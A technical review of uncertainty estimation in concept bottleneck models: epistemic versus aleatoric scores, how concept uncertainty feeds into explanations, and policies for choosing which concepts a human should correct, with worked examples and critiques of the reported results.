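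Epistemic uncertainty should also shrink as the training set grows. The evidence offered is a drop in the average size of the epistemic head's gradients, from 0.687 to 0.646, when the training data grew from a quarter of CEBaB to all of it. Gradient size measures how strongly training is still adjusting the head. A direct test would check whether the epistemic scores fell on new reviews.

### Whether anything tests the ambiguity score independently

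On CEBaB, HateXplain and GoEmotions, the aleatoric head is trained on annotator entropy, and its scores on new texts correlate with annotator entropy at 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68. These results show that a network can learn to predict disagreement. They don't show that separate heads find it better than an ensemble does, because the ensemble had no disagreement labels. When Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues trained the head without annotator entropy on CEBaB, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.25, below the ensemble's 0.41, so the advantage comes from the labels, as it does with CREDENCE.

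The two question-answering datasets could provide a more independent test, because their measure of ambiguity comes from word counts in Wikipedia instead of annotators. The head's correlations with this measure were 0.45 on MAQA\* and 0.42 on AmbigQA\*, compared with 0.25 and 0.21 for the ensemble. According to the main text, this measure differs from the head's training signal. But according to the caption of the hyperparameter table in the appendix, the head was trained on these datasets using the entropy of the same corpus-derived answer distributions. The caption is more plausible, since the questions have no concept annotations to train on.

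The paper also doesn't make clear which questions the head learned from. It lists 468 test questions for MAQA\* and 2,553 for AmbigQA\*, but no training questions for either. If the head learned from the questions it was tested on, a correlation as high as 0.91 would be unsurprising. Until the training data are clear, these results can't count as independent confirmation.

### Finding errors when the input is ambiguous

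Tomov and colleagues predict that ordinary scores will fail when ambiguity is high, so the most useful evidence for the epistemic score is how well it identifies errors at different levels of ambiguity. The table gives the chance that a wrong prediction has a higher score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Model | Low ambiguity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
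| MAQA\* | Ensemble | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MAQA\* | Separate heads | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| AmbigQA\* | Ensemble | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| AmbigQA\* | Separate heads | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CEBaB | Ensemble | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| CEBaB | Separate heads | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The ensemble is close to guessing on the most ambiguous questions, as the theory predicts, while the separate heads lose about half as much. The CEBaB rows call for some caution because the paper sets the threshold for high ambiguity at an entropy of 1.5, but the entropy over three possible answers can't exceed 1.10 nats. Those rows must therefore use a different scale or threshold.

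The epistemic head's whole advantage over the ensemble could also come from its training target, because it learned from the model's own errors and the ensemble didn't. A fair comparison would test it against an ordinary error predictor with no aleatoric head, such as the loss-prediction method in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. If that predictor did equally well, separating the two kinds of uncertainty would add nothing to error detection.

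Extra labels offer a way around the proof by Tomov and colleagues, at least for ambiguity. But the aleatoric head is also learned, so its estimates can be wrong for lack of knowledge too. Its training doesn't determine its output for the unfamiliar bird in photograph B, and it may predict disagreement about a tail that everyone would call long. CUB, the most common dataset for concept models, also lacks the repeated labels that this approach needs.

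The epistemic score should be tested against the gap between the model's prediction and the true distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests fourteen methods this way, using images with repeated human labels. It finds that the methods that do best on this test can differ from those that are best at detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing training examples. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic datasets with known true probabilities. For concepts, CEBaB's five votes could similarly be used to check whether, on average over many reviews, the epistemic score is higher where the predicted distribution is further from the votes.

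## Does concept uncertainty make explanations better?

A CBM explains a label by listing the concept values that its class predictor used. Researchers often add uncertainty to that list to make the explanation more reliable, but they may be answering any of three questions:

1. How sure is the model of each concept in the explanation?
2. If the class prediction is uncertain, which concepts does that uncertainty come from?
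3. How strong is the evidence that a concept matters to the model's decision at all?

The answers can differ for a single concept. For example, a model can predict with high confidence that a bird has a yellow belly, even though the belly contributes nothing to the model's uncertainty about the species. If the model is an ordinary network that never learned named concepts, there may also be little evidence that it uses the belly, even if the photograph shows it clearly.

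### How ProbCBM turns concept spread into class spread

Kim and colleagues claim that ProbCBM can explain an uncertain class by its uncertain concepts. The class predictor draws a position from each concept's 16-dimensional Gaussian, joins these positions into one long vector z and applies a linear map:

h = wᵀz + b

On CUB, z has 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers and h has 128. Each species has a learned anchor point in the 128-dimensional space, and a species gets a higher probability the closer its anchor is to h.

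Let μ be the mean of z and Σ its covariance, a diagonal matrix that holds the variances of all the concepts. The mean of h is wᵀμ + b. Subtracting this mean from h leaves wᵀ(z − μ), so the covariance of h is

E[wᵀ(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀw] = wᵀ E[(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ] w = wᵀΣw

A linear map of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so h follows N(wᵀμ + b, wᵀΣw). Kim and colleagues use the determinant of wᵀΣw as the class uncertainty.

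With two concepts of one dimension each and a one-dimensional h, the formula is easy to follow. Suppose "yellow belly" has a weight of 3 and a variance of 0.04, and "long tail" has a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1:

variance of h = 3² × 0.04 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61

The belly contributes 59% of the class spread, although its variance is 25 times smaller than the tail's. An explanation that ranked concepts by their own uncertainty would put the tail first.

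In more than one dimension, the determinant doesn't split into shares like this. Suppose the belly contributes variances of 1 and 0.1 in two directions, and the tail contributes 0.1 and 1. The determinant is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Removing either concept's variances reduces it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a fall of 92%, so each concept appears to cause nearly all of the uncertainty. The sum of the variances would split exactly, with 1.1 from each concept.

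ProbCBM's class score also leaves out any uncertainty about the class that doesn't come from the concepts. The mean μ doesn't appear in wᵀΣw, so the score is the same whether h is close to one species' anchor or halfway between two. It would be close to zero in Havasi and colleagues' example, where "fur" and "tail" are both certain but cat and dog are equally likely.

Some of the evidence for the score follows from its formula. Kim and colleagues report that class uncertainty fell as they corrected more concepts. But a correction sets a concept's variance to zero, which cannot raise the determinant, so wrong corrections would have lowered class uncertainty too. The printed formula also implies that class uncertainty is exactly zero once only seven of the 112 concepts are uncorrected, because the remaining 7 × 16 = 112 variances are too few to give a nonzero determinant in a 128-dimensional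 space.

Kim and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with images of four handwritten digits. When they covered the top half of one digit, the uncertainty for that digit rose sharply, and the class uncertainty rose with it. An explanation should behave this way, but they show it only through examples.

### A class score that splits by concept

Zhang and colleagues designed a class predictor whose score does split exactly. Each class has a prototype, a list of ones and zeros for the concepts that a typical member should and shouldn't have. The model chooses the class whose prototype is closest to the predicted concept values ĉ, and measures distance by adding up the gaps:

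d = Σₖ |ĉₖ − pₖ|

Here pₖ is the prototype's value for concept k. Their example has eight concepts and a distance of 1.4:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted value | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Concept 7 accounts for more than a third of the distance, so a person checking this prediction would probably look there first.

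This design also limits the influence of uncertain concepts. If two classes differ on one concept, that concept adds 1 − ĉ to the distance to the class that has it and ĉ to the distance to the class that lacks it. These amounts differ by 0.8 when ĉ = 0.9, but they are equal when ĉ = 0.5, so the concept then doesn't affect which class is closer. When Zhang and colleagues moved up to half of the concept values to the wrong side of 0.5, their model stayed more accurate than logistic regression on all three of their datasets.

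They call each gap an uncertainty, but a gap can also come from a confident prediction that differs from the prototype. If a species' prototype has a value of 1 for "red" and the model gives a brown female 0.02, the gap is 0.98, although the model is almost certain that the bird isn't red. An explanation should distinguish uncertainty about whether a bird is red from a confident prediction that it isn't, even though its species usually is.

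Zhang and colleagues also used the distance for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 95%. They measured the distance from each calibration image to its true class's prototype and set a threshold that 95% of these distances did not exceed. For a new image, the model returns every class whose prototype is within that threshold, and rejects the image if there are none.

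| Dataset | Accuracy of the closest class | Sets that contain the right class | Average set size | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.0% | 95.0% | 1 | 53.3% |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions, 5 diagnoses) | 64.8% | 94.4% | 3.38 | 0% |
| RIVAL10 (everyday objects, 10 classes) | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1 | 5.4% |

The 95.0% for CUB must cover only the non-empty sets, because more than half of the sets were empty and an empty set never contains the right class. The model therefore returned a set with the right species for about 0.467 × 0.95 = 44% of the images, far below the 95% that the method should achieve on new images like the calibration images. For about 32% of all images, the closest species was right but the model rejected the image. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on CUB was much lower in testing than in training, which might also explain why the threshold was too strict. The skin-lesion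 sets come close to the target, but they contain more than three of the five diagnoses on average, so they don't narrow the choice much.

### Explaining the uncertainty of a network without concepts

Most networks have no concept predictor. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a way to explain their uncertainty with concepts that an algorithm finds in the images:

1. Run the classifier on each image and estimate its uncertainty, for example by repeating the prediction with dropout.
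2. Divide the images into an uncertain group and a certain group.
3. Pass patches of the images through a separate foundation model (a large pretrained network) whose outputs are never negative. For each group, find a small bank of concepts that can be added together to approximate these outputs.
4. Use concept activation vectors, which are directions in the foundation model's internal space that stand for concepts, to explain the uncertainty for one image or for the whole collection.

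The third step uses non-negative matrix factorisation. If each row of a matrix A describes one patch, the method looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ UV

Each row of V is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one patch. Because concepts can only be added together, not subtracted, a concept often corresponds to a recognisable part or texture, such as leaves or water. The method needs no concept labels in advance, but a person has to look at the patches to decide what each concept shows.

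Comparing the two groups matters more than looking at either bank alone, because a concept such as sky could appear in both banks just by being common in bird photographs. Even a concept that appears only in the uncertain group may have several explanations. If "leaves" is typical of uncertain images, the leaves may hide the birds, as in photograph A, or the birds may belong to unfamiliar species that live in forests, which would be closer to photograph B.

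The concepts also come from the foundation model's internal space, not the classifier's, so they can describe what the uncertain images have in common without describing what made the classifier uncertain. Removing the leaves from a photograph and checking whether the classifier's uncertainty falls would test the explanation more directly.

### How sure anyone can be that a concept matters

Explanations of trained networks often give each concept an importance score, and these scores can be noisy. There may be too few photographs to identify a concept such as "long tail", the network may not represent tails clearly, or the list of concepts may not suit the task. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) accounts for some of this noise when calculating the scores.

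The method, called U-ACE, needs no concept labels. A model trained on images and text scores how well each image matches a concept's description. U-ACE then measures how well the concept can be predicted from the internal representation of the network it explains. The less predictable the concept is, the larger its noise value ε.

U-ACE then fits a linear regression that approximates the network's output from the concepts. The weight wₖ is the importance of concept k. If the measured value of the concept is off by εₖ, the regression's output is off by wₖεₖ. To keep these errors small, the method starts from a prior that favours small weights for noisy concepts:

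wₖ ~ N(0, 1/(κεₖ²))

where κ sets the strength of the prior. By the standard formula for Bayesian regression, the weights after seeing the data follow a Gaussian with covariance S and mean m:

S⁻¹ = βCᵀC + κ diag(ε₁², …, ε_K²)

m = βSCᵀy

C holds the concept values for every image, y holds the network's outputs for one class, and β is the inverse variance of the regression's errors.

For a single concept, suppose CᵀC = 100, Cᵀy = 50, β = 1 and κ = 100. Ordinary regression gives an importance of 0.50. The Bayesian estimate depends on the noise:

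| Noise ε | Importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 / 101 = 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50 / 200 = 0.25 | 0.07 |

The noisy concept gets half the importance, as intended. But its standard deviation is also smaller, because the prior keeps its weight closer to zero. A reader who saw "0.25, plus or minus 0.07" could confidently conclude that the concept matters little, even though the method had trouble measuring it. An explanation should therefore show ε next to the importance score.

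The paper tests U-ACE with irrelevant and misleading concepts on the list. The prior should help with an irrelevant concept that the network barely represents, because its ε is large. It offers less protection against a misleading concept that is easy to measure. Suppose "forest" and "long tail" have identical values in every image, with noise ε of 0.1 for the forest and 0.2 for the tail. The data can't determine how to divide the importance between them, so the prior divides it in proportion to 1/ε². The forest gets 80% and the tail 20%, whichever of the two the network uses.

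The paper also checks whether ε measures uncertainty correctly. For each concept, it trains a simple classifier on the network's internal representation, using human labels, and treats the classifier's error rate as the true uncertainty. It then compares this error rate with ε and with simpler alternatives, such as repeating the whole estimation with different random seeds and subsets of the data. The weakness of repetition, as described earlier, is that every run can make the same mistake.

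With human concept labels, TCAV, an older method for estimating concept importance, gave better explanations than U-ACE on the CUB dataset. This suggests that U-ACE is most useful where such labels are missing.

### Models that act on concept uncertainty

The class predictor can still use a concept that is shown to be uncertain. ReCBM, the model by Sui and colleagues, uses uncertainty to limit how much each concept influences related ones. It learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others, and which exclude each other.

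Suppose the model gives "yellow crown" a probability of 0.2 with the maximum uncertainty of 1. It gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the two tend to occur together with a strength of 0.8. The belly's evidence has a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, ignoring a further reduction for concepts that disagree with their neighbours:

evidence for the crown = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

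evidence against it = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072

These give a proposed probability of 0.648 / 0.72 = 0.9. The total evidence, 0.72, sets the fraction of the gap that the crown's probability moves towards this proposal, which is 0.72 / (1 + 0.72) = 0.42. If nothing else limits the step, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.42 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.49. ReCBM repeats the update five or ten times.

Two other controls limit how much the receiving concept's prediction changes. The model allows larger changes when the prediction is uncertain or when strong evidence contradicts it. At the end, the model mixes some of the original prediction back in if that prediction was confident and the related concepts provided little evidence.

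The implication rule's printed formula counts the absence of the first concept against the second as strongly as it counts its presence in favour. This is odd because "all-black plumage" implies "black wings", but a bird without all-black plumage can still have black wings. Training can weaken such a link, but only by weakening both effects together.

Sui and colleagues tested ReCBM on CUB, on photographs of white blood cells and on synthetic data about computer logins. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the concept predictions, either by setting them to 0.5 ("missing") or by reversing them. The table gives accuracy averaged over all corruption levels and all three datasets.

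| Test | Best other model | ReCBM |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, with missing values | 64.7% | 86.6% |
| Classes, with missing values | 70.5% | 73.7% |
| Concepts, with reversed values | 56.4% | 76.0% |
| Classes, with reversed values | 36.1% | 57.6% |

However, every corrupted concept was given an uncertainty of 1, as in training, so ReCBM's input marked the errors. An ordinary CBM has no input for that information. In the test with reversed values, reversing every marked value again would restore the original predictions exactly.

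To measure how useful such marking is, Sui and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they reversed half of the concept predictions, then set the uncertainty to 1 for a growing share of the reversed ones without correcting them. Concept and class accuracy both rose as they marked more. So a person who can see that leaves hide the tail, but doesn't know whether it is long, could help this model by marking that concept as uncertain. The simulated person marked only real errors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people mark correct predictions by mistake.

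The controls on influence matter most when the wrong concepts are active. With half of the blood-cell concepts reversed, class accuracy was 76.0% for the full model and 14.7% when every concept could pass evidence freely. With half of the concepts missing, accuracy was 95.3% and 90.6%, respectively.

But refinement can make the explanation harder to interpret, because the refined value for "yellow crown" may come mostly from what the model found in the belly rather than the crown. Showing the original and refined values side by side would make the difference clear.

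Sui and colleagues also used the relations to shorten explanations. For 166 of the 200 bird species, they found a small set of concepts, 8.4 out of 112 on average, that preserved the full model's accuracy on validation images. Given the true values of these concepts, the model could tell whether a bird belonged to the species with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. This is the average of the share of that species' birds it accepts and the share of other birds it rejects. A short list can be good evidence for a species without being enough to identify it. If both shares were 97.4%, the model would accept about five birds of other species for every correct one, because there are 199 other species.

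### Giving the reader the certainty of each concept

An uncertainty score improves an explanation only if the reader can use it. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* tested this with language models as the readers. Each model had to name an image's class from a list of attributes, without seeing the image, once with the attributes alone and once with a certainty next to each. The attributes were the same both times, so any difference in accuracy came from adding the certainties.

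The certainties for CUB were the original annotators' marks, such as "probably". For SUN, a collection of photographs of places, they were scores from BLIP, a vision-language model, for how well each attribute matched the image. For the skin lesions of Derm7pt, they were the confidences of classifiers trained to detect seven medical findings. The tasks were easier than classifying the full datasets, with only seven to nine bird species, four kinds of place, and a choice between malignant and non-malignant lesions.

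The table gives macro-F1 scores without and with the certainties. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages the scores over the classes. The maximum is 100.

| Language model | CUB, 7 species | SUN | Derm7pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 46.8 → 54.2 | 60.7 → 86.8 | 50.5 → 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 92.4 | 60.1 → 63.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 69.2 → 73.9 | 81.8 → 88.4 | 54.4 → 54.7 |

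Every score rose. With eight or nine bird species, the gains ranged from 2.0 to 7.8 points.

On SUN, leaving out the certainties probably removed information about whether each attribute was present, as well as how uncertain it was. The study ranked 20 attributes by their BLIP scores and always listed the top ten, whether or not the photograph showed them. Without the scores, the language model couldn't distinguish a clearly visible attribute from one that was only tenth best. The CUB result better shows the effect of uncertainty alone, because those lists contained only attributes that a person had marked as present.

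The study also checked whether the scores had to match the attributes. It put the ten SUN attributes in random order and then either left out the scores, attached the right ones, or shuffled the same scores among the attributes:

| Language model | No scores | Correct scores | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.0 | 65.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.5 | 64.4 | 46.9 |

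The language models did much better with correct scores than with shuffled ones, so they were using the link between each score and its attribute. But two of the three models also did better with shuffled scores than with no scores, by 7 and 8 points. Some of the benefit for those two may come from simply having numbers in the list, so the shuffled condition is a better baseline than the list without scores.

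When the certainties changed Llama's answer on a skin lesion from wrong to right, its prediction became slightly less confident on average, with entropy rising from 0.674 to 0.686 nats. The maximum for two classes is 0.693, so most of these predictions were close to even both before and after the change.

There is little evidence on whether concept uncertainty would help people. The evaluations of ProbCBM, U-ACE, ReCBM and the prototype model of Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the explanations or made better decisions with them. Two other studies involved people but didn't test how they used a model's uncertainty. Collins and colleagues collected uncertainty from 89 people to study how models used their answers, and Wang and colleagues had crowd workers judge which concepts were relevant to a question.

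The results for language models may not carry over to people, who can usually look at the photograph themselves. Vision-language models are a closer comparison because they also received the image. On CUB, adding the annotators' certainty changed these models' scores by −0.1 to +2.1 points, much less than for the models that received only text.

A study with people could use the shuffled control too. One group would see the concepts alone, a second would see them with the model's real uncertainties, and a third would see the same uncertainties attached to the wrong concepts. If the second group did no better than the third, the uncertainties would not be helping people judge individual concepts, even if both groups found the explanations more trustworthy than the first group did. The researchers would also need to analyse correct and incorrect predictions separately, because a display that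 makes people doubt every prediction would help them catch errors but also lead them to reject correct answers.

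## Choosing which concepts a person should check

A person correcting a CBM's concepts usually has time to check only a few, so the system needs a rule for choosing which ones to ask about. The obvious rule, asking about the most uncertain concept, can waste the person's time because that concept may have almost no effect on the predicted class.

Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of concept values, and a concept with weight w has a calibrated probability p. A correction replaces p with 1 or 0. The score therefore changes by w(1 − p) with probability p, and by −wp with probability 1 − p. The standard deviation of this change is

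|w| √(p(1 − p))

A person's answer about a concept at 0.5 with a weight of 0.1 typically moves the class score by 0.05. For a concept at 0.8 with a weight of 3, the typical move is 1.2, which is 24 times as far, even though that concept is less uncertain. But if one class is ahead by 10 points, neither answer will change the decision.

### Scores for uncertainty, influence and cost

Later work on this problem builds on two papers, *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023). Shin and colleagues scored each concept and corrected the highest-scoring concepts first. In the formulas below, ŷ is the predicted distribution over classes, ŷ₁ is the distribution after the person answers yes, and ŷ₀ is the distribution after the person answers no.

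- Uncertainty is the entropy H(p).
- Contribution is Σⱼ |p ∂fⱼ/∂p|, the effect of the concept's current value on the output for each class j, summed over the classes.
- Expected change is (1 − p) KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + p KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ), the average shift in the class prediction.
- Expected entropy drop is H(ŷ) − (1 − p) H(ŷ₀) − p H(ŷ₁). The paper prints this with the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concepts first.

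These scores can disagree completely. The table applies three of them to a two-class model that currently gives each class a probability of 0.5.

| Concept | Uncertainty | Contribution | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, weight 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.05 | 0.0003 nats |
| p = 0.8, weight 3 | 0.72 bits | 2.40 | 0.116 nats |
| p = 0.99, weight 3 | 0.08 bits | 2.97 | 0.005 nats |

Each score ranks a different concept first. Contribution is highest for the concept at 0.99, although the person would almost always confirm it. Expected change accounts for both how likely a correction is and how much effect it would have.

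In this example, the expected entropy drop equals the expected change because the two classes start out equally likely. The two scores differ when the model is confident. If a class has a probability of 0.95 and an answer would lower it to 0.5, that possible answer raises the concept's expected change but reduces its expected entropy drop. Choosing concepts by entropy drop can therefore skip the questions most likely to expose a confident mistake.

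On the CUB bird photographs, correcting concepts in order of uncertainty, the simplest score, halved the species error after 12 concepts, compared with 43 in random order. When each correction covered a whole group of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, it took 7 of the 28 groups in order of uncertainty and 11 in random order. Random choice is a weak baseline here because CUB models typically get about 95% of the 112 concepts right, so most random checks only confirm a correct prediction.

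Shin and colleagues also tried an ideal rule that uses the true labels to correct the largest concept errors first. It did exceptionally well on all their datasets, even though it ignores influence. This suggests that finding mispredicted concepts mattered more in their tests than finding influential ones.

No practical score was best in every case. On SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease, expected change did best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller. The results also depended on how Shin and colleagues trained the model. With sequential or joint training, corrections on SkinCon made the diagnoses worse whichever score they used. On CUB, the entropy drop did worse than random choice with either kind of training. In synthetic data with very noisy inputs, uncertainty did worse than the other scores, probably because the uncertainty of a very inaccurate concept predictor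 is a poor indicator of its mistakes.

Expected change needs more computation because it runs the class predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for 112 concepts. At the speed Shin and colleagues measured, this takes about 7 milliseconds, while CUB's annotators needed about 0.7 seconds per concept, so the person's time matters more than the computing time. Shin and colleagues also found that it can be better to share a fixed total of corrections across a batch of images than to give every image the same number, because difficult images can then get more.

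Chauhan and colleagues put the person's time directly into their policy, called CooP (short for Cooperative Prediction). Each concept gets the score

α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

CooP scales uncertainty and influence from 0 to 1 and sets its three weights using validation data. A person checks the concept with the highest score, and the system recalculates the scores using the answer. This repeats until the budget is used up. Because CooP adds uncertainty and influence instead of multiplying them, a concept with a predicted probability of 0.5 can still score highly even if it has no effect on the class.

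Another problem with the printed formula for influence is that rises and falls in probability can cancel, because the formula averages the predicted class's probability over the possible answers before taking the absolute difference from its current value. For example, if a concept has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 3 in an undecided two-class model, the answer will move the class probability to either 0.82 or 0.18. The average is still 0.5, so the influence is zero, even though the answer would determine which class the model predicts. Influence alone still beat a fixed order of questions on CUB, so perhaps the experiments used a different version of the formula.

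Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, on chest x-rays from CheXpert and on knee x-rays. It did better than any fixed order on all three. The size of the gain is unclear, because the abstract reports 5–10% over "competitive baselines" after five questions, while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. On CUB, uncertainty and influence together worked better than either alone.

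For the chest x-rays, each finding was given a cost of 1, 3 or 10, based on how hard experts said it is to label. CooP performed better for the same total cost when it used these costs than when it ignored them. But on all three datasets it performed well below Skyline, an idealised policy that is given the true class and always picks the correction that most raises the probability of that class.

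Under these policies, a concept is worth checking only for its own effect on the class. A stochastic CBM also updates related concepts, using the confidence-region rule described earlier, so a question may be worth asking for what the answer reveals about other concepts too.

### Training a model to ask

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, object that CooP and expected change look for answers that would change the prediction, which may not be answers that would make it right. No policy can check this when the model is in use, because the true class is unknown. During training, however, the true class is available, so they train a policy to imitate Skyline. Their model, IntCEM, is a concept embedding model with an added network that outputs a probability for each possible next question. Each training step works as follows:

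1. The procedure corrects a random quarter of the concepts, on average.
2. The policy chooses another concept and the model receives its true value. This repeats up to six times.
3. A loss penalises the policy at each step for choosing a different concept from Skyline.
4. Another loss penalises errors in the class prediction, both before and after the chosen corrections.

For T corrections, the loss in the fourth step is

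(loss before + γᵀ × loss after) / (1 + γᵀ)

With the usual setting, γ = 1.1, an error after six corrections counts 1.77 times as much as an error before them. This weighting rewards the model for using the corrections well, which ordinary training doesn't do.

The learned policy matched or beat CooP and was up to about twice as fast. Training the model to receive corrections seems to have mattered even more than choosing them well. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts was more accurate than an ordinary concept embedding model with concepts chosen by Skyline. When nobody made any corrections, this training lowered accuracy only slightly. On CUB, the best IntCEM was 78.0% accurate at identifying species, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary model.

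However, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in IntCEM than in CBMs or ordinary concept embedding models. A correction in IntCEM selects one of the concept's two vectors, and these vectors can also carry information about the species. When someone confirms a long tail, some of the improvement may therefore come from information unrelated to tails.

Wrong corrections also do more harm to a model that responds strongly to corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models whose internal features match their concepts more closely gain more from correct corrections and lose more from incorrect ones.

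### Correcting a model trained on wrong labels

The most uncertain concepts may be especially worth checking if the training labels were unreliable. The main evidence comes from *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, in which Park, Mun and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) reversed each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability and changed class labels at the same rate. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong concept and class labels together.

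The table shows species accuracy on CUB before and after corrections.

| Wrong labels | No corrections | 5 random | 5 most uncertain | 10 random | 10 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 76.8% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 82.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 10.7% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, correcting the five highest-entropy concepts recovered 20.9 of the 24 points lost. But five corrections also improve the model trained on clean labels, to 81.8%. When both models get the same number of corrections, the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 10.6 after five corrections and to 5 after ten. Corrections therefore make up for much of the damage, but less than a comparison with the uncorrected clean model suggests.

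The loss of accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues classed as susceptible because their accuracy fell by more than the average. With 20% of the labels wrong, the model predicted the susceptible concepts correctly 66% of the time and the others 99% of the time. Among the susceptible concepts, entropy was moderately correlated with the loss of accuracy (0.31). Entropy is therefore an imperfect guide to which concepts the noise has damaged, but a user can calculate it without a second model trained on clean labels, whereas calculating the loss of accuracy requires one.

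When 40% of the labels are wrong, corrections hardly help. This may be partly because the noise makes every concept look uncertain. A calibrated model gives a clearly visible concept a probability of 0.6 and a clearly absent one 0.4. Both have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so entropy does little to show which concepts a person should check. The class predictor also performs worse, because it learned the wrong weights for many concepts. Even when Park and colleagues corrected every concept, accuracy reached only 53.1%.

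Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. When 20% of the labels were wrong, training models with this method raised accuracy to 54.2% without corrections and to 75.2% after the five most uncertain concepts were corrected.

Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be spread this evenly. People make more mistakes on difficult concepts, and they may repeat the same mistake on similar images. A model trained on such labels can learn to predict the wrong label with high confidence, so a policy based on entropy would not select that concept for a person to check.

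### CREDENCE's correction experiment

Park and colleagues ranked concepts by total uncertainty. CREDENCE, the text model with separate epistemic and aleatoric scores, makes it possible to ask which kind of uncertainty a person should look at. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the concepts with the highest score of each kind with their "ground-truth" labels and measured the gain in class accuracy:

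| Dataset | Highest epistemic score | Highest aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short texts labelled positive or negative) | +2.1 points | +19.1 points |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | +6.4 points | +18.7 points |

They conclude that a limited budget should go to checking concepts with high aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that this is because people disagree about concepts that strongly influence the label, while the model's epistemic uncertainty mostly concerns rare cases that matter less.

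The gains are large. However, the paper reports correcting the top five concepts, while CEBaB has only four, and the appendix doesn't resolve this. If the experiment had corrected all four, both policies would have made the same corrections and produced the same gain, so it must have corrected fewer than four or used a different list of concepts.

A more serious problem is that the reported gain of 19.1 points on SST-2 is impossible for any version of CREDENCE in the paper's main results. Those versions classify between 88.6% and 91.2% of the SST-2 texts correctly, so perfect predictions would add at most 11.4 points. The experiment may have used a weaker model or a harder subset of the texts, but the paper describes neither.

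The results also come from few runs, two on SST-2 and one on CEBaB. Mukherjee and colleagues say they compared both policies with random selection, but they don't report the random results. Without them, we can't tell whether selecting by aleatoric uncertainty finds more useful concepts than random selection or selecting by epistemic uncertainty finds less useful ones.

The explanation about influence is testable because CREDENCE's class predictor is linear, so its weights show how much each concept matters. If checking concepts with high aleatoric scores helps because those concepts have large weights, a policy that chooses concepts by weight should do at least as well. The experiment doesn't include such a policy, or one based on plain entropy, so it is weak evidence for checking ambiguous concepts first.

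### What counts as the correct value

The "ground truth" in that experiment is doubtful. A language model supplied the concept labels for SST-2, so "correcting" a concept there means changing it to match that model's label. On CEBaB, 52.2% of the annotators' concept labels are "unknown", and the paper doesn't explain what value the experiment inserted for them. If most annotators couldn't tell from a review how noisy the restaurant was, neither "noisy" nor "quiet" is a correct label for that review.

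Studies of bird photographs have the same problem, though it is harder to notice. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, CooP selects questions about the wing shape of a bird with closed wings and about a tail colour hidden in shadow. They present these as good questions because the model can't infer the answers from the image. But a person looking at the same photograph probably couldn't either. The simulated person can answer only because CUB's standard labels describe the species.

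Shin and colleagues tested how much these results depend on species-level labels by repeating the corrections with the original labels for individual photographs. Correcting concepts at random or in order of uncertainty then didn't reduce the species error at all, and correcting the largest errors first stopped helping after about 10 concepts. The finding that 12 corrections halve the error therefore depends on using species-level labels, which can be wrong for individual birds. Some black terns, for example, have white underparts, but the species label is "black", so the correction that helps the model is false for those birds.

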